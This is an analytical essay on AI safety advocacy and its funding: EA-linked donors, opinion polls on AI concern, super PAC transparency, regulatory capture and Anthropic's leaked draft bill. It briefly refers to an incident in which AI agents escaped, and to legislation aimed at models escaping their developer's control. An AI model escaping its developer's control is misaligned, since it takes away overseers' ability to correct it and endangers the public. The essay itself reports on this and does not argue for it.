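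The story also spread for a simpler reason: Anthropic's leaders largely confirmed what Coxon, a departing employee, said about the company, and reporters will cover that without anyone paying them. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Dario Amodei then said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

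| Evidence | What it shows | What would show a hidden plan |
|---|---|---|
| Two nonprofits helped with the letter | Open coordination | Drafts of the letter that already planned to use a security failure |
| Hedley's forum account, talk and former job | Long acquaintance with the movement | Instructions or money for the letter from a funder |
| Adler's political donation | Shared political aims | Messages about the letter between Adler and Anthropic or the PAC |
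| Two bills within two days of the disclosure | Legislators with drafts or ideas ready | Bill text that came from the letter's organisers |
| Coxon's fellowship and scholarship | Earlier interest in AI risk | Messages that agreed a date or a publicity plan |

Industry-linked groups also try to influence public opinion. Model Republic analysed more than 10,000 posts and found that such groups had amplified the attacks on safety advocates. This finding needs the same caution as Wang's. It doesn't prove that the groups coordinated, since people with a common interest often repeat a message without a common plan, or that the accusations are false. But it does mean that organised groups have helped spread both concern about AI and hostility to the people who voice it.

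### What the polls show

Opinion polls are a better test of whether the money created the fear. In 2015, when Open Philanthropy was only starting to fund AI safety, Monmouth University found that 44% of Americans were worried that intelligent machines might one day threaten human existence. By early 2023, the share had risen to 55%. Films and novels had depicted murderous machines long before these organisations began making grants.

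The Pew Research Center has asked a broader question more often: whether people are more concerned or more excited about the growing use of AI in daily life.

| Pew survey of US adults | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% |
| December 2022 | 38% |
| August 2023 | 52% |
| August 2024 | 51% |
| June 2025 | 50% |

Nearly all of the increase in public concern about AI came in the eight months when ChatGPT was spreading. Coefficient Giving's spending on technical safety more than tripled between 2024 and 2025, yet concern stayed about the same. If the spending were the main cause of the fear, the two would probably have moved together more closely.

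The timing doesn't rule out some influence from the movement. The Future of Life Institute's call for a six-month pause in AI development appeared in March 2023, and the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction followed in May. Both made headlines worldwide during the same eight months, so Pew's figures can't separate their effect from ChatGPT's. However, the extinction statement owed much of its publicity to its signatories, who included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

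In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, about half of adults in Italy and Greece were more concerned than excited about AI, much the same as in the United States, compared with only 16% in South Korea. EA-linked funders probably spend far less in Italy and Greece than in the United States, so their spending is a poor explanation for the differences in concern between countries.

It is harder to say whether concern rises after incidents. Nolan and Forlini cite a Politico poll from September 2026 in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. They think hostility to AI has grown since the administration began mocking "doomers". They may well be right, but the poll came after the agents' escape, the letter, Coxon's resignation and the mockery, so it can't show which of them affected opinion. Its wording also differs from Monmouth's, so comparing the two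 results can't establish a trend.

People's answers about AI depend heavily on what pollsters ask. Many will agree that AI might destroy humanity when a question suggests it, but they also have many other worries. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in August 2025, 71% were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, and 61% were concerned about the energy it uses. Pew asked people who rated AI's risks to society as high to explain why in their own words. The most common answer, given by about a quarter, was that AI would weaken human skills and relationships. Voters' rejection of data centres in November 2026 likewise had more to do with electricity bills, water and pollution than with superintelligence. EA-linked groups have spent comparatively little on these subjects.

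### Do warnings of extinction distract people?

Critics such as AlgorithmWatch object instead that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI is already doing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They registered their plans in advance and ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits. They then rated how much various dangers worried them.

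The headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. For ordinary readers, worrying about one doesn't seem to reduce worry about the other. Participants were much more concerned about the immediate harms, whichever headlines they read.

The result supports the movement's critics in one respect, because it shows that a few headlines can raise people's fear of catastrophe, at least for the few minutes before they answer a survey question. If EA-funded journalism produces more such headlines, it probably increases that fear somewhat. The experiments did not measure how long the effect lasts or how years of repeated warnings affect people.

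Surveys also can't show whether warnings distract officials or funders. A respondent can worry about several risks at once, but committees have limited time for hearings, and a foundation that gives $1 million to study rogue AI can't also spend that money on studying discrimination. Testing whether the warnings distract these institutions would require records of hearings, staff time and grants from before and after the warnings became common.

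## Whose interests does this influence serve, and who can hold it to account?

Critics say that a few rich donors direct the AI-focused groups linked to effective altruism (EA), that voters can't see who pays, and that the resulting rules protect Anthropic. The evidence is strongest for the complaint about secrecy. Some of Anthropic's own lobbying fits the complaint that the rules protect it, but several safety groups publicly attacked the company's draft bill in October 2026.

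### Donors whom nobody elected

Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna are the main funders of Coefficient Giving, which makes about three quarters of EA-linked AI grants. The couple and their staff therefore have a large say in which of AI's dangers get researchers, fellows and lobbyists, but voters can't remove them the way they can remove a senator.

Dario Amodei drew the same complaint in early December 2026, when he described his own lobbying in a long post. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), Amodei wrote several alternative structures for SB 1047, the Californian bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. He also drafted most of Anthropic's letter proposing amendments and phoned the governor. One reader asked why the head of a private AI company was designing American law. Terry (2026) had just complained in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress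 to Regulate AI*, published in the conservative National Review, that Amodei wanted Washington to impose his own rules on every leading AI company.

Supporters reply that every campaign needs funders, and that this one asks for what the public wants. Anthropic (2026) cites a poll in which 69% of Americans thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. Brad Carson, co-founder of Public First Action, argued in a press release quoted by Axios that the political risk now lies in ignoring the demand for safeguards. The industry's network, Leading the Future, also depends on a few donors, and its case for lighter rules is less popular.

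Majority support for more AI regulation is good evidence against the charge that donors are forcing unwanted rules on the country, but it doesn't show support for any particular bill and is weak evidence of the public's priorities. The Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for stricter limits on political money, cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area, mainly because of concerns about the environment and their quality of life. EA-linked groups have spent little on that issue. Their donors decide which public concerns get full-time lobbyists, and voters have no say in that decision.

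Elected officials can still refuse, of course. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 despite the amendments and the phone call.

### Who paid for Public First's advertisements?

Public First Action lists accountability and transparency as its top AI policy issue but won't say who funds its election work. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* criticised this in April 2026. The group's only publicly known donor was Anthropic, which had barred it from spending the company's $20 million on federal elections. But Public First Action had already passed at least $5.5 million to its super PACs. That money must have come from other donors, and voters could not find out who they were.

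Transformer relies on Coefficient Giving to cover most of its costs. That tie makes its criticism more credible here, because it embarrassed a group on Transformer's own side of the argument.

Public First Action declined to discuss its donors. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley who had openly given $500,000 to one of the super PACs, told Transformer that the arrangement "seems pretty standard". Many political groups do the same, but that doesn't help a voter who wants to know who paid for an advertisement. Fear of retaliation from an administration that attacks effective altruists by name would be a better defence, and might justify hiding small donors, but it is much less persuasive for people who put large sums into elections. Cohen and the Anthropic researchers Jan Leike and Peter Lofgren were willing to give under their own names.

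The hidden share has probably grown since April. Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, and a person familiar with the gifts told Axios that only $20 million came from Anthropic. The donors of some of the other $60 million or so are publicly known, because they gave directly to the super PACs. InternetUA's *Anthropic та OpenAI інвестують майже $30 млн у виборчий процес у США* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Amodei and five employees gave more than $2.2 million this way.

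Leading the Future is more open about its donors. As a super PAC, it has to list them, and they aren't hidden behind a nonprofit. Its openness has limits, though. It also funds Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) that almost certainly has other donors it doesn't name. The AI company Perplexity, a government contractor that isn't allowed to spend money on elections, gave Leading the Future $100,000 through a legally separate entity called Perplex AI.

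Leading the Future's affiliates may also be hiding whom they pay. Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) says the group complained to the Federal Election Commission in May 2026 that two of them, American Mission and Think Big, were using shell companies to conceal their spending. Each had sent more than 90% of its spending to two Delaware corporations, over $10 million in all. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) adds that both corporations were registered on the same day and list mail centres as their addresses. If the complaint is right, voters can see who funds Leading the Future but not what the money buys. Public First Action conceals its donors.

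### How safety rules could protect a leading company

Regulatory capture happens when rules or regulators come to serve a private interest instead of the public. AI safety rules could come to serve a leading developer in several ways.

The simplest way that AI rules can favour large companies is through the cost of compliance. Suppose a law costs each developer $5 million a year in tests and paperwork. That is 0.05% of revenue for a company earning $10 billion, but 25% for a start-up earning $20 million. Legislators can avoid this by exempting small developers. SB 1047, for instance, would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Anthropic likewise wants transparency rules to cover only the companies with the most powerful models, and says it is not trying to hold back smaller ones.

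An exemption protects start-ups, but it can also discourage a challenger that is about to outgrow it from expanding further. A company planning a $110 million model might spend only $99 million to keep the exemption, and so stay behind the leaders.

Delaying releases can also help the leading company. If every new model needs three months of testing before release, the company with the best model already on sale keeps its customers in the meantime. If it earns $1 billion a month, the delay protects up to $3 billion of sales from a better rival.

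Some rules are also harder for developers of open models to follow, because anyone can download these models and the developer can't recall the copies. A company that runs its models only on its own servers can switch one off when a regulator tells it to. According to 凤凰网, some of Amodei's critics think his real motive is to restrict open models because they threaten Anthropic's business.

### Which rules did Anthropic support?

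Leading developers have mostly not welcomed safety rules. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, and OpenAI's president funds campaigns against strict state laws. This is evidence against the claim that the rules protect leading developers in general, but the narrower claim that they favour Anthropic over its rivals is harder to dismiss.

| Rule | Anthropic's position | Likely commercial effect |
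|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, 2024 | Asked for changes, then gave cautious support | New duties for all large developers, including Anthropic |
| SB 53, 2025 | Supported it | Small cost to leading companies, most of which already published safety plans |
| Federal override of state AI laws | Against it unless Congress passes a strong law | Override would save all developers money |
| Limits on chip sales to China | Supports them | Hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors |
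| Its own federal draft, 2026 | Circulated it in Congress | Fewer state rules, and a high bar for blocking a model |

The evidence in the table is mixed. Supporting SB 53 required little sacrifice from Anthropic, so the company would have backed the bill whether it was sincere or calculating. The evidence from SB 1047 is similarly ambiguous. Amodei says he believed the governor would almost certainly veto the bill unless at least one big AI company was neutral. His amendments may therefore have given the bill its best chance, but they also made it easier for Anthropic to accept.

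Anthropic's actions after SB 53 passed are better evidence of its sincerity. Amodei says the company pushed for stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and played a key role in an Illinois law that he calls the strongest in the country. Those bills would have burdened Anthropic too. But this is his own account, written when critics were accusing the company of talking about safety while lobbying for weaker rules. Drafts of the state bills and Anthropic's letters about them would show how much it asked for.

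### What the $20 million was for

When Anthropic announced its first gift to Public First Action in February 2026, it listed four goals: more openness from AI companies about their models; a strong federal law, with no override of state laws until Congress passed one; limits on chip exports; and rules aimed at AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks. Anthropic denied that these policies served its own interests, arguing that they would bring more scrutiny to companies like itself.

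That is true of the transparency rules but less true of the export limits. When Anthropic gave another $20 million in July, it also called for action against "distillation attacks", in which a competitor trains a model on the outputs of a better one. There is a real national security argument for both measures, and both would also protect Anthropic's lead over Chinese companies.

Much of the press misreported the purpose of the first gift. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) has the mistake in its headline. Neither Anthropic nor Public First Action corrected these reports. Anthropic disclosed the restriction only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the law that bars government contractors from making political contributions. Until then, politicians could easily believe that one of the world's richest AI companies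 would pay to defend them. The misunderstanding probably helped Public First, and a sentence in the original announcement would have prevented it.

The restriction also leaves groups a good deal of freedom. Public First Action ran an advertisement saying that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asking people to phone him about AI safeguards. It did not tell anyone how to vote, so it need not count as campaigning under the tax rules, even though a candidate would welcome it.

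### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been quietly showing to congressional offices. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes its main terms. The Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Outside evaluators would check the models, and AI companies could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result.

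Safety advocates thought this was far too weak. Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI predicted that evaluators, who would need no licence, would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Nathan Calvin of Encode pointed out that the court would have to consider the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it in use. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as safe, so only Congress could tighten the rules later. Hashim credits the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security and models that escape. But the draft would have overridden state laws on advanced AI, including the Illinois law that Amodei is proud of.

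*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes and disputes a statement defending the draft by Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal lobbying. Cimino said the draft only put some of the company's published ideas into legal language for a few offices that had asked. He also said that the damage thresholds came from California law and that the courts should guard against abuse of such a large power. He promised to narrow the override of state laws. Amodei later took responsibility for the mistakes, but said he had never read the text, because it was not a serious attempt to pass a law.

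If so, the draft is weak evidence of what Anthropic would accept in the end. It is still evidence of carelessness, because text a company gives to legislators can easily become the starting point for a bill.

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic put its business interests first. Hashim thinks it was protecting itself from a hostile government, which it had reason to fear after the Pentagon's attacks earlier in the year. Either way, Anthropic was acting in its own interest, as critics who allege capture would expect of a company. But those critics also say that the safety groups serve Anthropic, which did not hold in this case. Encode and Transformer both attacked the draft within days, even though Encode had sided with Anthropic over SB 53 and Transformer depends on a funder whose main donor invested in the company.

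### Too close to the industry to restrain it?

Williams accuses effective altruists of nearly the opposite of what the Trump administration alleges. He thinks the movement is too closely tied to AI companies and too willing to let machines inherit the future, so he wants humanists to lead instead. His essay appeared on 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, worries about the IPO because it made many employees with some sympathy for the movement very rich.

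Shares create a conflict of interest even for someone who plans to give the money away. An employee might own $10 million of Anthropic shares and plan to donate 80% of them to AI safety groups. If a strict new law cut the share price by a quarter, the employee would lose $2.5 million, $2 million of which would have gone to those groups. A group that campaigned for the law and got 40% of its budget from such donors would lose about 10% of its income if they cut their gifts in proportion.

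A company's interests can affect its employees' donations without anyone giving an order, because donors tend to fund people they know and work they understand. Someone who has spent five years at Anthropic may well prefer funding a new method of testing models, which the company can use, to funding a campaign for a ban on superintelligence.

Staff have also moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic, including Holden Karnofsky and, in November 2025, Joe Carlsmith. Carlsmith had led a research team at Open Philanthropy and was joining Anthropic to help design the character of its model, Claude. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) says he showed the essay to communications staff at both organisations before publishing it, though he was speaking only for himself. He deserves credit for disclosing this, which also shows how awkward it can be to write frankly about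 a past funder and a future employer at once.

Williams's charge is too strong as a description of 2026. Safety groups attacked Anthropic's bill, and 1,300 AI company employees signed the July letter asking for a slowdown. The charge is more convincing as a warning, because the largest donations from Anthropic's shareholders are probably still to come. Researchers could test the warning over the next five years by comparing the budgets of groups that demand binding limits on AI companies with those of groups whose work the companies find useful. It would be supported if the groups demanding limits struggled to raise money while the others grew.

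### Is Anthropic's money industry money or EA money?

The Campaign Legal Center counts Anthropic as part of "Big AI" and includes its gifts in the industry's total of over $180 million. Conservative critics count Anthropic's money as effective altruist money. Strom (2026) makes the link in the title of *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI*, and the Bull Moose Project adds Anthropic's donors to its EA total. Torres, a critic on the left, also calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization".

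The choice changes the result a great deal. With Anthropic's second gift, Public First Action is known to have raised roughly $100 million.

| Anthropic's $40 million counted as | Industry money | Safety money | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry money | $180 million | $60 million | 3 to 1 |
| EA money | $140 million | $100 million | 1.4 to 1 |

The first row shows safety campaigners as a small opposition to a rich industry, while the second shows them as nearly its equals. These sums are rough because the $180 million may include gifts from Anthropic's staff to the same groups, and because so many of Public First Action's donors are anonymous that outsiders cannot tell how many are effective altruists.

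Anthropic's leaders don't all fit the EA label either. Co-founder Tom Brown gave $250,000 to the Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC, and $5,300 to Marsha Blackburn's campaign for governor of Tennessee, according to *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes* (Shultz, 2026). Critics who count all Anthropic money as EA money would have to include those gifts, which are hard to reconcile with the claim that the movement is left-wing. Naming the donor and the donor's financial interest in each case is more informative.

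### The same rules for everyone

The Campaign Legal Center wants stronger disclosure laws, better enforcement of the rule that super PACs act independently of candidates, and an end to unlimited election spending by companies and billionaires. Ending unlimited spending would require a Supreme Court reversal or a constitutional amendment. Groups could adopt most of the following rules immediately.

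| Rule | Some of those it would affect |
|---|---|
| Before an election, name everyone who gave $10,000 or more towards campaigning, even through a nonprofit | Public First Action, Perplexity |
| Name the businesses that finally receive campaign money | Leading the Future's affiliates |
| Publish the conditions on a large gift when announcing it | Anthropic |
| Publish any legal text given to officials | Anthropic, RAND, the sponsors of state bills |
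| Declare shares in AI companies and recent jobs there, and stay out of decisions that affect those companies | Grantmakers, evaluators, fellows |
| Name your own funders and business ties when criticising somebody else's | Transformer, the Bull Moose Project, the New York Post, the Campaign Legal Center |

The rule about shares would be the hardest to follow, because so much of the field's future money may come from Anthropic shareholders. Those donors could give to a fund whose trustees hold no AI shares, and the trustees could promise each group several years of support. A group with five years of funding secured could call for limits on Anthropic without risking its survival.
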